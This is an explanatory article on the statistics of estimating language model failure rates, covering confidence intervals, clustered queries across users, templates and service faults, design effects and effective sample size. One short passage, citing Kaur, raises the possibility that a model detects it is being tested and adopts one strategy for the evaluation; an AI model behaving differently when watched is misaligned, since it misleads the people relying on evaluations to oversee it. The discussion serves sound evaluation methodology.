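# Clustered Queries and Correlated Failures in Estimates of Language Model Failure Rates

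## What a failure-rate estimate assumes about its queries

A language model takes text as input and produces text as output, and the same input can yield a different output each time. Some outputs are unacceptable, such as an invented citation, working instructions for a poison, or a refusal to help when the model should have. The failure rate is the share of a model's outputs that are unacceptable in a stated population of use. Nobody can read every output of a widely used model, so developers and auditors estimate the rate from a sample, using statistical methods long established in surgery and polling.

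A *query* is one input to the model, for which someone judges one output. A *failure* is an output that a stated rule counts as unacceptable. The *evaluation sample* is the set of queries used to test the model, and *deployment* is the model's actual use. According to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day.

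The rule for what counts as a failure matters as much as the sample. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three nested rules. The strict rule counts only harmful outputs, the medium rule adds every output that fails to refuse, and the broad rule adds gibberish. Widening the rule can raise the count but not lower it, so readers need to know which rule was used to interpret the rate.

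### From a count to an interval

If a model fails on k of n queries, the natural estimate of its failure rate p is k/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses an example from Anthropic, which disclosed that its model Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 test prompts. If each prompt counts as one query, the estimate is 4/328, or 1.22%.

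How far might that lie from the true rate? Score each outcome 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A single outcome then has variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent outcomes add, so the sum of n outcomes has variance np(1 − p), and dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n². That leaves p(1 − p)/n. Its square root, with the estimate in place of p, is the binomial standard error:

√(0.0122 × 0.9878 / 328) ≈ 0.0061, or 0.61 percentage points.

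*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for yes-or-no scores and uses the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% confidence interval. Here that interval runs from 0.03% to 2.41%.

The factor 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent outcomes approaches a bell curve. Four failures are too few for the curve to fit well. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept the method for benchmarks with thousands of examples but find that on small ones it usually makes error bars much too short. When failures are rare, the problem extends to larger samples, because the fit depends on the number of failures as well as on n. With no failures, the standard error is zero, which would make the evaluator certain that the model never fails.

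The Clopper-Pearson interval, also known as the exact interval, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which four or fewer failures in 328 would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which four or more would occur that often. Kaur gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, noticeably higher at both ends than the bell-curve version. "Exact" means that the interval is guaranteed to cover the true rate at least 95% of the time, but only if the outcomes are independent.

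The case of zero failures has a simple answer. If each of n independent queries passes with probability 1 − p, all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983 for medical use. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury. Depending on the series, these results were compatible with a risk of four in 1,000 or of twelve in 100. They derive the rule for "n independent observations", meaning patients or operations.

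The same arithmetic now appears in AI evaluation. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials as enough to bound the failure rate below 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The multiplier 3 is for a one-sided bound at 95% confidence, and other sources use different multipliers. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so with zero failures its upper limit is a 97.5% bound, about 3.7/n. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports an upper bound of 0.00053% for a model that never failed at an evaluation size of one million, which is 5.3/n and corresponds to 99.5% confidence.

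### Representative samples and independent samples

All of these formulas require the trials to be independent and to come from the operating distribution, the mix of inputs the system receives in use. *R-BED* states both requirements. The phrase "random sample" tends to conflate them, but either can hold without the other.

A sample is representative if its queries resemble those the model receives in deployment. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that evaluation and deployment queries have the same distribution. Many tests deliberately depart from this assumption. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes test conversations selected because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. Even a million independent conversations selected this way would not provide an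 estimate of the failure rate in deployment. In a counterexample from Kaur, every failure lies in a region of inputs that the test almost never samples but users almost always visit, so a test that finds no failures puts no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment.

Links between questions are a problem only when someone generalises from the sample to a larger population. NIST, the US standards institute, separates "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy" in its 2026 publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. The trade outlet Executive Gov describes the first as performance on a fixed set of questions and the second as performance across a broader population of similar ones. For a claim about the fixed set, the questions are the whole population, so the only randomness is in the model's outputs. Miller generalises explicitly, by treating the questions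 in an evaluation as draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population".

Outcomes are independent if knowing one leaves the odds of the others unchanged. Suppose that a shop's prompt template, the fixed text into which each customer's question goes, contains a confusing line about refunds. If one query through that template fails, we should expect the next one to be more likely to fail than the average query. The estimate of the average rate can still be unbiased if the evaluator picks templates fairly, because samples with too many bad templates balance samples with too few. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* multiplies a failure rate by the expected number of queries to get the expected number of failures in deployment. That part of the forecast still holds, because expected values add up whether or not the outcomes are linked. But the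 stated precision is no longer valid, because the variance formula adds up variances as if the outcomes were independent.

Evaluators do not always give representativeness and independence equal care. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that translates plain-language descriptions into a formal engineering notation and corrects its output until a checker finds no errors. All 604 test cases, each a prompt paired with one of four backend models, ended without errors, giving a Clopper-Pearson upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate. The paper limits this claim to the tested mixture and explicitly excludes arbitrary inputs, which is appropriate caution about representativeness. But it also models the outcomes as a Bernoulli process, which assumes that each outcome is independent of the others. If the same prompts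 went to all four models, one hard prompt could have caused four failures, and treating the cases as 604 independent trials would overstate the evidence.

### A hundred queries that amount to two

A *cluster* is a group of queries that share a source, such as a user, template, application or conversation, and so tend to fail together. The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two queries from the same cluster. It is 0 if the shared source makes no difference and 1 if the queries in each cluster either all pass or all fail.

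Take the extreme case. People use a model through a very large number of templates, all equally busy. On a tenth of the templates the model always fails and on the rest it never does, so the true failure rate is 10%. An evaluator picks two templates at random and sends 50 queries through each. Only three results are possible:

| Bad templates among the two | Chance | Failures in 100 queries | Exact 95% interval, if all 100 were independent |
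|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 0 | 0% to 3.6% |
| One | 18% | 50 | 40% to 60% |
| Both | 1% | 100 | 96.4% to 100% |

Over many repetitions the estimate averages 10% (0.18 × 50% + 0.01 × 100%), which is the true failure rate. But none of the three intervals contains 10%, so a method meant to cover the true rate 95% of the time never covers it here.

The evaluator has 100 outcomes but only two independent observations, one for each template. At a 10% failure rate, 100 independent queries would give a standard error of 3 percentage points. The actual standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 2), or about 21 points, the same as for two independent queries. The variance is 50 times the binomial value, a ratio statisticians call the design effect. Sending 5,000 queries through each template instead of 50 would not reduce the standard error. If no query fails, which is the most likely result, the rule of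 three would give a 95% upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, but the correct bound for two independent observations is about 78%.

Real clusters are seldom so uniform. Miller describes a sliding scale between clusters that each count as a single observation and clusters whose queries all count separately. Even a weak correlation within a cluster can matter a great deal. If two queries in a cluster each fail at an average rate p, and their failures have correlation ρ, the chance that one fails given that the other has failed is p + ρ(1 − p). When p is 1% and ρ is only 0.1, that chance is 10.9%, nearly eleven times the average rate.

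Whether outcomes count as independent also depends on the claim. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sends the same prompt to a model many times and treats each run as an independent trial. This is reasonable for its purpose because, with the prompt, model and settings fixed, the outputs are separate draws from one distribution, and they estimate the failure rate for that prompt only. If someone pools the runs from many prompts to make a claim about new prompts, however, each prompt is a cluster. Miller warns against computing a standard error over all the pooled answers in this case, since several answers to one question are not independent draws.

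Evaluators can also make draws independent through how they sample. In one simulation, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) treats each session as one unit and draws 3,000 sessions independently and uniformly, with replacement, from a population of 4,961. The draws are independent with respect to that population, however similar the sessions are. This guarantee does not cover claims about next year's users, whose sessions are outside the population. Likewise, an evaluator who picks single queries at random from a full traffic log has independent draws from that log, even if it contains many groups of related queries. The binomial formula goes wrong when evaluators collect queries in groups, such as one user's whole history or fifty variants of one template, and then count every query as an independent draw.

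### Per query, per conversation, per user

Even when every failure is counted correctly, the failure rate depends on whether it is measured per query, per conversation or per user. Suppose 200 users each have five conversations of ten queries, for a total of 10,000 queries in 1,000 conversations. If 100 queries fail, the failure rate per query is 1%. If those failures fill ten conversations that belong to two users, then 1% of conversations and 1% of users are affected. If each failure instead happens to a different user, 10% of conversations and 50% of users are affected. Converting one rate into another requires knowing how the failures are grouped, and a claim of "1%" that names no unit could describe failures that affect two users or a hundred.

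OpenAI has published estimates for ChatGPT both per user and per message. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The user figure is seven times the message figure in the first case and five times in the second. These estimates measure signs in what users write, not model failures, but the choice of unit can change a failure rate in the same way. For suicide, the estimates are 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but these differ in definition as well as unit. The user figure covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts.

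The choice of unit also affects how much each user's experience counts. Suppose one automated application sends 9,000 of 10,000 queries and has no failures, while 100 people send ten queries each and 5% of theirs fail. The failure rate is 0.5% per query but 5% for the average person. Both figures are correct, but the first is useful for predicting how many failures a day's traffic will produce, and the second for telling a new customer what to expect.

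Testers face the same choice when they count their own attempts. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, basing each on the reply to the last, has run only one trial.

For the Claude 2 result, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of the 328 prompts and scored all 1,640, but the four flagged cases are prompts. Kaur thinks a claim about deployment needs the rate per response, because users receive responses. The disclosure does not give enough information to calculate that rate. If a single bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the four prompts could represent anywhere from four to twenty bad responses, a rate between 0.24% and 1.22%. The exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% applies only to the rate per prompt.

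## Why failures in real use come in groups

Most conversations with a language model do not affect one another, but their failures can still be correlated if they depend on the same thing, such as a prompt template or a faulty server. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists users, incidents, retrieved documents, caches and serving routes among the things that requests can share. Within a single conversation, an early mistake can also cause later ones.

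The strength of the correlation depends on how much failure rates differ between clusters. Suppose that each cluster has its own failure rate, p_c, and that its queries fail independently at that rate. Two queries from different clusters both fail with probability p², where p is the average rate. For two queries from the same cluster, the probability is the average of p_c², which exceeds p² by exactly the variance of p_c. Dividing that excess by the variance of a single outcome gives the intra-cluster correlation:

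ρ = Var(p_c) / [p(1 − p)]

Suppose a model fails on 0.5% of queries in nine templates out of ten and on 5.5% in the tenth, for an average of 1%. The variance of the failure rates is 0.000225, so ρ is about 0.023, and after one query fails, another from the same template has a 3.25% chance of failing.

Failures cluster by source, such as a template, user or server, only if many queries share a source and failure rates differ between sources. Researchers can use usage logs to find out whether many queries share a source, but they must judge the outputs to find out whether failure rates differ, and most usage studies do not do this.

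### Users

People return to the same topics, in the same language and with the same phrasing. If a model handles Vietnamese tax law badly, someone who asks about it every week will run into that weakness repeatedly, while someone who only asks for English recipes never will. Zhao takes the point from traditional software, where two people can run the same program and one keeps entering inputs that trigger a fault while the other rarely does.

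These habits are stable. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot over six months of 2024. As individuals kept using it, their messages became 6–10% more complex, measured by sentence length, and task completion rose by at most 2%. They also used it for 10–30% fewer distinct purposes and subjects. Changes in the user population as a whole were about three times as large as those within individuals, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users, and differences between frequent and occasional users were ten times as large. Someone whose requests suit the model poorly will probably keep sending such requests.

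Hicke and Tomlinson also offer some evidence that outcomes differ between users. People active on 26 or more days completed summarisation tasks 19 percentage points more often than people active on ten or fewer. But a language model decided which tasks counted as complete, and completion is hard to judge. When Hicke and Tomlinson labelled 300 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, they agreed on only 62%. Many of their disagreements concerned conversations with no real task, such as one in which the user typed only "Hi". The gap may therefore reflect how concretely frequent users phrase their requests more than how often the model fails them.

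Intent also clusters by user, and OpenAI's weekly estimates for ChatGPT allow a rough check. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the average active user sends m messages a week, the average flagged user sends m/7 flagged messages. OpenAI's post does not give m, but if it were 35, flagged users would send five such messages each on average. If the same messages were spread randomly across users, about 0.35% of users would send at least one, five times the reported share. For emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the user percentage is five times the message percentage, so the same assumption gives seven flagged messages per flagged user. If a model responds badly to such messages, its failures will be concentrated among very few people.

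This calculation assumes that OpenAI counts a user whenever it flags one of that user's messages. OpenAI also warns that it has to accept some false positives to detect such rare conversations. If those false positives are spread across many users, the real cases are more concentrated than the published figures suggest.

### How unevenly queries are spread over users

Clusters differ in size as well as in failure rate. In the original *WildChat* (2024), 1,009,245 conversations came from 204,736 internet addresses, or about five per address. Some addresses in the larger release, WildChat-4.8M, had far more. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses from it, which were 0.2% of the addresses but held 677,000 conversations, 21% of the total.

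Some of them were probably shared networks, since the filter targeted addresses linked to several countries, states or languages as well as very busy ones. The remaining addresses average 1.4 conversations each, which probably understates repeat use because people change networks and devices. LMSYS-Chat-1M, the other well-known public set, cannot settle the question because, according to a comparison in *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026), it has no user identifiers.

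Commercial traffic can be far more concentrated. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed requests to models on Alibaba's cloud, where a "client" is either a person or an application that serves many people. In the traffic to one general-purpose model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. Nixon and colleagues studied a year of traffic on another platform, where 314,970 users sent 6.12 billion requests. The mean was over 19,000 requests per user, but most users sent relatively few and a small number sent very many. Nixon and colleagues suspect that these heavy users include automated applications, proxy services and software agents.

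If an evaluator draws 1,000 requests at random from the Alibaba log, about 900 will come from those 29 clients, or 31 from each on average. Such a sample represents the log well but is weaker evidence about later traffic, because a change at one client can shift the overall failure rate. An average client among the 29 sends 3.1% of all requests, so if it adopts a prompt that raises its failure rate from 1% to 50%, the overall rate rises from 1% to about 2.5%.

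Small studies can have the same imbalance. The ten participants in *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's long-term conversations, contributed between 115 and 12,627 turns each. An average over all turns would give the most talkative person about 110 times the weight of the least talkative.

### Prompt templates and system prompts

A template gives the model the same wording thousands of times. So does a *system prompt*, the instructions a developer places before every conversation in an application. If that wording is ambiguous or conflicts with what users ask for, every conversation that uses it has the same problem.

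Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the largest accuracy gap between prompt formats with the same meaning was 76 percentage points. The model, LLaMA-2-13B, is now old, and most templates will matter much less. Still, a developer's choice of format applies to all of an application's users.

Many conversations in the public data come from templates. Hicke and Tomlinson call a conversation templated if at least 100 conversations begin with the same 500 characters. In WildChat-4.8M they found 774 templates, which account for 39% of the conversations. The ten most common account for over 15%. The most common, an instruction to play a character in a group chat for the game Blockman Go, appears in 200,698 conversations, or 6.27% of the dataset. The second most common, a request for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, appears in 145,547.

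How much repetition researchers find depends on how they look for it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) applies two other tests to the same release. It first removes identical conversations and later filters the remaining English ones by repeated seven-word sequences.

| Test for copies in WildChat-4.8M | Conversations tested | Share caught |
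|---|---|---|
| Identical conversation (surplus copies only) | 3,199,860 | 10% |
| Same first 500 characters in at least 100 conversations | about 3.2 million | 39% |
| Frequently repeated seven-word sequences (English only) | 1,016,665 | 76% |

The 39% probably understates templated use, because the test misses templates whose variable text comes near the start. The 76% may be too high, because people who have never seen each other's prompts can use the same seven words in a row. Neither figure applies to an ordinary consumer chatbot. WildChat's operators offered free access to GPT models in exchange for the logs, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that the resulting dataset over-represents heavy users and automated use.

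Grouping conversations by user would miss much of this repetition. After September 2024, templated conversations and apparent users in WildChat-4.8M both surged, while the share of conversations from returning users dropped. This was probably because automated traffic arrived from many addresses. An evaluator who treated each address as a cluster would count conversations from a single template as thousands of independent users.

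Researchers often thin out such copies. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), a paper on models that imitate users, reports a WildChat template used in as many as 81,196 conversations and removes all near-duplicates before training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) keeps at most five prompts that share their first 100 characters. Thinning makes a dataset more varied, which suits both papers' purposes, but it changes what a failure rate measures. With a limit of five, the Blockman Go template would shrink from one conversation in 16 to almost none. The resulting rate would reflect how the model does across the variety of prompts people write, but would be a poor measure of how often it fails in the traffic it receives.

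Commercial logs seldom include the text of requests, but they can still show repetition. When a request opens with text that a server has recently processed, the server can reuse its earlier work. Nixon and colleagues found that, for most requests, this reuse covered either almost none of the input or almost all of it. High reuse may come from a template, but it may also come from a long conversation, because each new turn repeats everything before it.

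Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a faulty change to the system prompt of the company's coding tool. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had found no problem in weeks of internal testing. After users complained, it ran broader evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance, and removed the line on 20 April. A 3% drop is hard to notice in any one conversation, but the same line affected otherwise unrelated users for four days.

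### Applications

An application can cause failures that have nothing to do with its wording. Its developer chooses the model, the settings and often a retrieval source, which is a collection of documents that the application searches for passages to put in the prompt. Zhao uses the example of a customer-support assistant that answers billing questions from policy documents. If one of those documents is out of date, customers who phrase their questions very differently will get the same wrong answer, and these errors will all stop when someone replaces the document.

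Default settings also expose many users to the same failures, because few people change them. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. Users began to report that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users kept the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

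Sometimes grouping queries by application, by model or by user gives almost the same clusters. Of the 9,174 models in the traffic that Nixon and colleagues studied, 5,252 were private. Individual users had deployed these for restricted access, in some cases after training them further on their own data. A flaw introduced by that training would affect only that user's traffic.

Clusters can also sit inside larger clusters, as workers do inside firms. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the business version of ChatGPT, with one sample of over 17 million messages from more than 1,500 organisations. They found that firms use it for widely different purposes, and that users within a firm span many job functions and levels of seniority. Two colleagues may have different habits but still work with the same company documents and jargon. An analyst who groups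 queries only by worker would treat those colleagues as independent.

### Repeated outputs from one query

A single query can produce many outputs, because users ask for another answer, software retries automatically, and evaluators sample each prompt several times. These outputs all share the same *elicitation probability*, the chance that an output sampled for that query shows the failure.

A repeat is as informative as a new query if every query has the same elicitation probability, and adds nothing if each query either always fails or never does. Retries can make the imbalance in a traffic log worse because people are more likely to try again after a bad answer, so the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities also tend to produce the most repeats.

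A slightly reworded query has its own elicitation probability, and the results of Sclar and colleagues show that it can differ greatly from the original's. Failures on near-copies from one template may therefore be less strongly correlated than failures on repeats of one exact query. Measuring the difference requires judged outputs.

### Faults in the service

Failures can also come from the systems that run the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three separate faults degraded responses from its Claude models in August and early September 2025.

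The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced load between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

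Anthropic calls its routing "sticky" because once the wrong server had handled a request, that server was likely to handle the follow-ups. Suppose sessions have 20 requests each and 0.8% of all requests are misrouted. If each request were routed independently, 15% of sessions would have at least one misrouted request, and usually only one. If every request in a session went to the same server as the first, only 0.8% of sessions would be affected, but all 20 of their requests would be misrouted.

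The 30% figure is compatible with sticky routing, because each new session gives a user another chance of being misrouted. Even if each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouting. The 0.8% and 16% figures refer to all Sonnet 4 requests, while the 30% figure refers to users of one product. None of these is strictly a failure rate, because Anthropic did not say how many misrouted requests ended in an unacceptable answer.

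The rate of misrouting also depended on which platform customers used. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and was less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. If an evaluator had sent 100,000 test queries through Vertex AI, on average fewer than one would have reached a wrong server.

The other two faults grouped failures by hardware and timing. From 25 August, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third fault, in a compiler, appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). Unrelated users whose requests were in the same batch could therefore be affected together, and the same prompt could work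 on one attempt and fail on the next.

A later fault in Claude Code affected people depending on how they worked. From 26 March to 10 April 2026, if a session sat idle for more than an hour, Claude Code dropped the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after that. The model became forgetful and repetitive for people who took long breaks, but worked normally for others.

Some faults affect nearly all users for a short time. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) reports that a network misconfiguration on 14 December 2025 stopped requests to several Claude models from completing for 78 minutes. A dropped request leaves no output to judge, so whether it counts as a failure depends on how the test defines failure. If it does count, a test at 1:30 p.m. that day would have found almost nothing but dropped requests, while a test at noon would have missed them all.

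### Causes that every cluster shares

A bad template raises the failure rate only for its own queries. An evaluator who samples more templates will include some bad ones and many good ones, and the average failure rate will settle near the true rate. Sampling more templates does not help when one cause affects all of them.

Write the failure rate of cluster c in period t as p + a_c + b_t. Here a_c is the cluster's own departure from the long-run average p, and b_t is a departure that every cluster shares in that period. If an evaluator takes many queries from each of K randomly chosen clusters in a single period, and gives each cluster equal weight, the variance of the estimate is roughly

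Var(a_c)/K + Var(b_t).

The first term shrinks as K grows, but the second stays the same. The second term also can't be detected from the sample, because b_t shifts all the clusters together and so, unlike a_c, creates no differences between them.

Suppose a model fails on 1% of queries on 95% of days, and on 11% on the remaining days, when a fault affects everyone. Its long-run failure rate is 1.5%. A million otherwise independent queries on an ordinary day would give an estimate of 1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, which is too low by fifty times the standard error. Sampling on several days helps, but two weeks of daily samples would still miss every bad day 49% of the time if bad days fell at random. Real faults often last for days, which makes the samples more likely to miss them all.

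A shared cause that never changes does no such damage, because its effect is part of the rate being estimated. Every query to one version of a model uses the same weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so an estimate for that version includes their effect. But the estimate can be wrong for the next version. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards in challenging mental health conversations by 65%. An estimate of that rate from before the update would have been nearly three times the new rate, however many users it covered.

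Tests can also share a condition that hides failures. When Anthropic investigated the fault that erased earlier reasoning in Claude Code, an unrelated change to how the tool displayed that reasoning suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so the company missed it even when testing the public version. Similarly, a workaround from December 2024 masked the compiler fault of 2025 until Anthropic removed the workaround in August 2025. Before then, more test queries of the same kind would not have exposed the fault.

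Kaur raises the more troubling possibility that a model infers it is being tested and adopts one strategy for the whole evaluation. Every output would then depend on that one decision. A thousand outputs without a failure, each from a different template, would mostly be evidence of how the model behaves when tested, and it could behave quite differently in deployment.

The judge is another shared cause, since evaluators often use one language model to score all the outputs. Zhao notes that such judges can favour longer answers or answers like their own. If the judge misses a certain kind of failure, it misses it in every cluster and every period. A second judge may not help, because two judges can agree and still share the same bias. Zhao proposes having experts check a subset of the outputs and estimating the judge's errors from those cases.

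## The design effect and effective sample size

The *design effect* is the ratio of an estimate's variance to the variance that the same number of independent queries would give. It was 50 for two templates that each either always fail or never fail. For less extreme clusters, it depends on their size and on the intra-cluster correlation ρ.

### The variance of a sum

Suppose an evaluator draws K clusters of m queries each, so that n = Km. The variance of the number of failures is the sum of the n individual variances, each p(1 − p), plus the covariance of every ordered pair of outcomes. Pairs from different clusters have a covariance of zero. Pairs from the same cluster have a covariance of ρp(1 − p), because a correlation is a covariance divided by the variance. Each query shares its cluster with m − 1 others, which makes n(m − 1) such pairs, so

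Var(sum) = np(1 − p) + n(m − 1)ρp(1 − p).

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the estimated failure rate:

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. It is 1 when ρ is 0 and m when ρ is 1. Dividing n by it gives the *effective sample size*, n_eff, the number of independent queries that would give the same precision.

The formula comes from survey sampling. Interviewers save on travel by questioning several households in one street, but neighbours tend to resemble each other, so each extra household adds less information than one across town would. The statistician Leslie Kish set out the formula in his 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, applies it to models that sort texts into categories, where one author may have written several of the texts.

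As m grows, n_eff approaches K/ρ, or 1/ρ for a single cluster, so adding queries from the same clusters can increase it only up to that limit. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a paper on using people's preferences to compare models, shows that matching n₀ independent judgments takes n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ) correlated judgments from one cluster. At ρ = 0.05, it takes 19 correlated judgments to match 10 independent ones and 361 to match 19, and no number of them can match 20.

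### Two hundred templates

Suppose an evaluator sends 50 queries through each of 200 templates and finds 40 failures in 10,000 queries, a failure rate of 0.4%. Suppose also that ρ is 0.05. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for trials that assign whole clinical sites or teaching programmes to an intervention, but ρ may be different for prompt templates.

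| | If all queries were independent | With ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Design effect | 1 | 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 |
| Effective sample size | 10,000 | about 2,900 |
| Standard error | 0.063 percentage points | 0.117 percentage points |
| 95% interval | 0.28% to 0.52% | 0.17% to 0.63% |

The estimate is still 0.4%, but the interval is wider by a factor of about 1.86, the square root of the design effect. Doubling the number of queries per template to 100 would raise the effective sample size to only about 3,400, while using the same 10,000 extra queries on 200 new templates would raise it to about 5,800.

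At a failure rate of 0.4%, 2,900 independent queries would contain about 12 failures, so the bell-curve interval is less trustworthy here than a count of 40 suggests. Anglin found in simulations that accurate intervals for nested texts also need adjusted degrees of freedom, which determine how far the multiplier must exceed 1.96. n_eff describes only the variance. Kaur calls it a heuristic when used in an exact binomial formula, and it can mislead when no query fails.

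### Why the heaviest users dominate

Real clusters differ in size. If cluster j has m_j queries, it contributes m_j(m_j − 1) ordered pairs, and the same derivation gives a design effect of 1 + (m̃ − 1)ρ, where

m̃ = Σm_j² / Σm_j = m̄(1 + CV²).

Here m̄ is the mean cluster size and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. m̃ is the average over queries of the size of each query's cluster, and it is larger than m̄ because large clusters contain more of the queries. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, traces this version to work by Moulton in 1986 and by Katz and colleagues in 1993.

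The design effect depends on the squares of the cluster sizes, so a single user can account for most of it. Suppose 900 users send ten queries each and one user sends 1,000. The heavy user sends a tenth of the queries but accounts for 92% of the correlated pairs, which raises m̃ to 109. At ρ = 0.05, the design effect is then 6.4, and the 10,000 queries are equivalent to about 1,560 independent ones. Using the mean of 11 queries per user instead of m̃ would give a design effect of only 1.5.

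Deleting that user's queries would raise the effective sample size to about 6,200, but as with thinning out templates, the estimate would no longer describe the actual traffic.

If the 29 clients behind 90% of the traffic in the Alibaba log were equally busy, each would supply about 310 requests in a random sample of 10,000. With ρ = 0.05, a claim that extends to other clients would have a design effect of about 15 and an effective sample size of about 670. Unequal traffic among the 29 clients would reduce the effective sample size further.

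The formula assumes that a cluster's size is unrelated to its failure rate and that ρ is the same in large and small clusters. Noonan checked it on a public dataset of 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions, each solution scored for how likely it was to lead to a correct answer. For the rate of scores below a cutoff near the 90th percentile, the formula gave an effective sample size of 812, while resampling whole questions and measuring the spread directly gave about 1,300. Questions with more partial solutions tended to have lower scores. This probably explains much of the gap, since the formula came much closer among questions with similar numbers of partial solutions. The formula underestimated the effective sample size here, but it could overestimate it in other data.

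### Estimating ρ

As derived earlier, ρ is the variance of failure rates across clusters divided by p(1 − p), the variance of a single outcome. The remaining share of that variance, 1 − ρ, is within clusters.

Evaluators cannot simply take the variance of the observed cluster rates, because those rates would differ by chance even if every cluster were identical. Fifty queries at a true rate of 0.4% usually produce no failures but sometimes produce one, which looks like a rate of 2%. A common estimator, from the analysis of variance (ANOVA), subtracts this chance variation. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* gives it as

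ρ̂ = (MSB − MSW) / [MSB + (m − 1)MSW].

MSB, the between-cluster mean square, is m times the variance of the observed cluster rates. MSW, the within-cluster mean square, is the average variance of outcomes inside a cluster. If all clusters have the same true rate, MSB and MSW both estimate p(1 − p), so ρ̂ should be close to zero. ρ̂ can fall below zero by chance, and it slightly underestimates ρ on average.

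The 40 failures in the template example could have fallen in many ways. These four arrangements all give the same failure rate:

| Where the 40 failures fall | Pairs of failures that share a template | Estimated ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 templates with one, four with two | 4 | 0.000 | 1.0 | 9,900 |
| 30 templates with one, one with ten | 45 | 0.042 | 3.1 | 3,250 |
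| Ten templates with four | 60 | 0.058 | 3.8 | 2,600 |
| Two templates with 20 | 380 | 0.387 | 19.9 | 500 |

With 200 templates of 50 queries, there are 245,000 pairs of queries that share a template. The expected number of these pairs in which both queries fail is about four if outcomes are independent and about 53 if ρ = 0.05. The estimate of ρ therefore depends on a few dozen pairs, which are not independent of one another. In the second row, all 45 pairs in which both queries fail come from one template. An evaluator whose sample missed that template would have found 30 failures in 30 different templates, estimated ρ at slightly below zero, and concluded that clustering was harmless.

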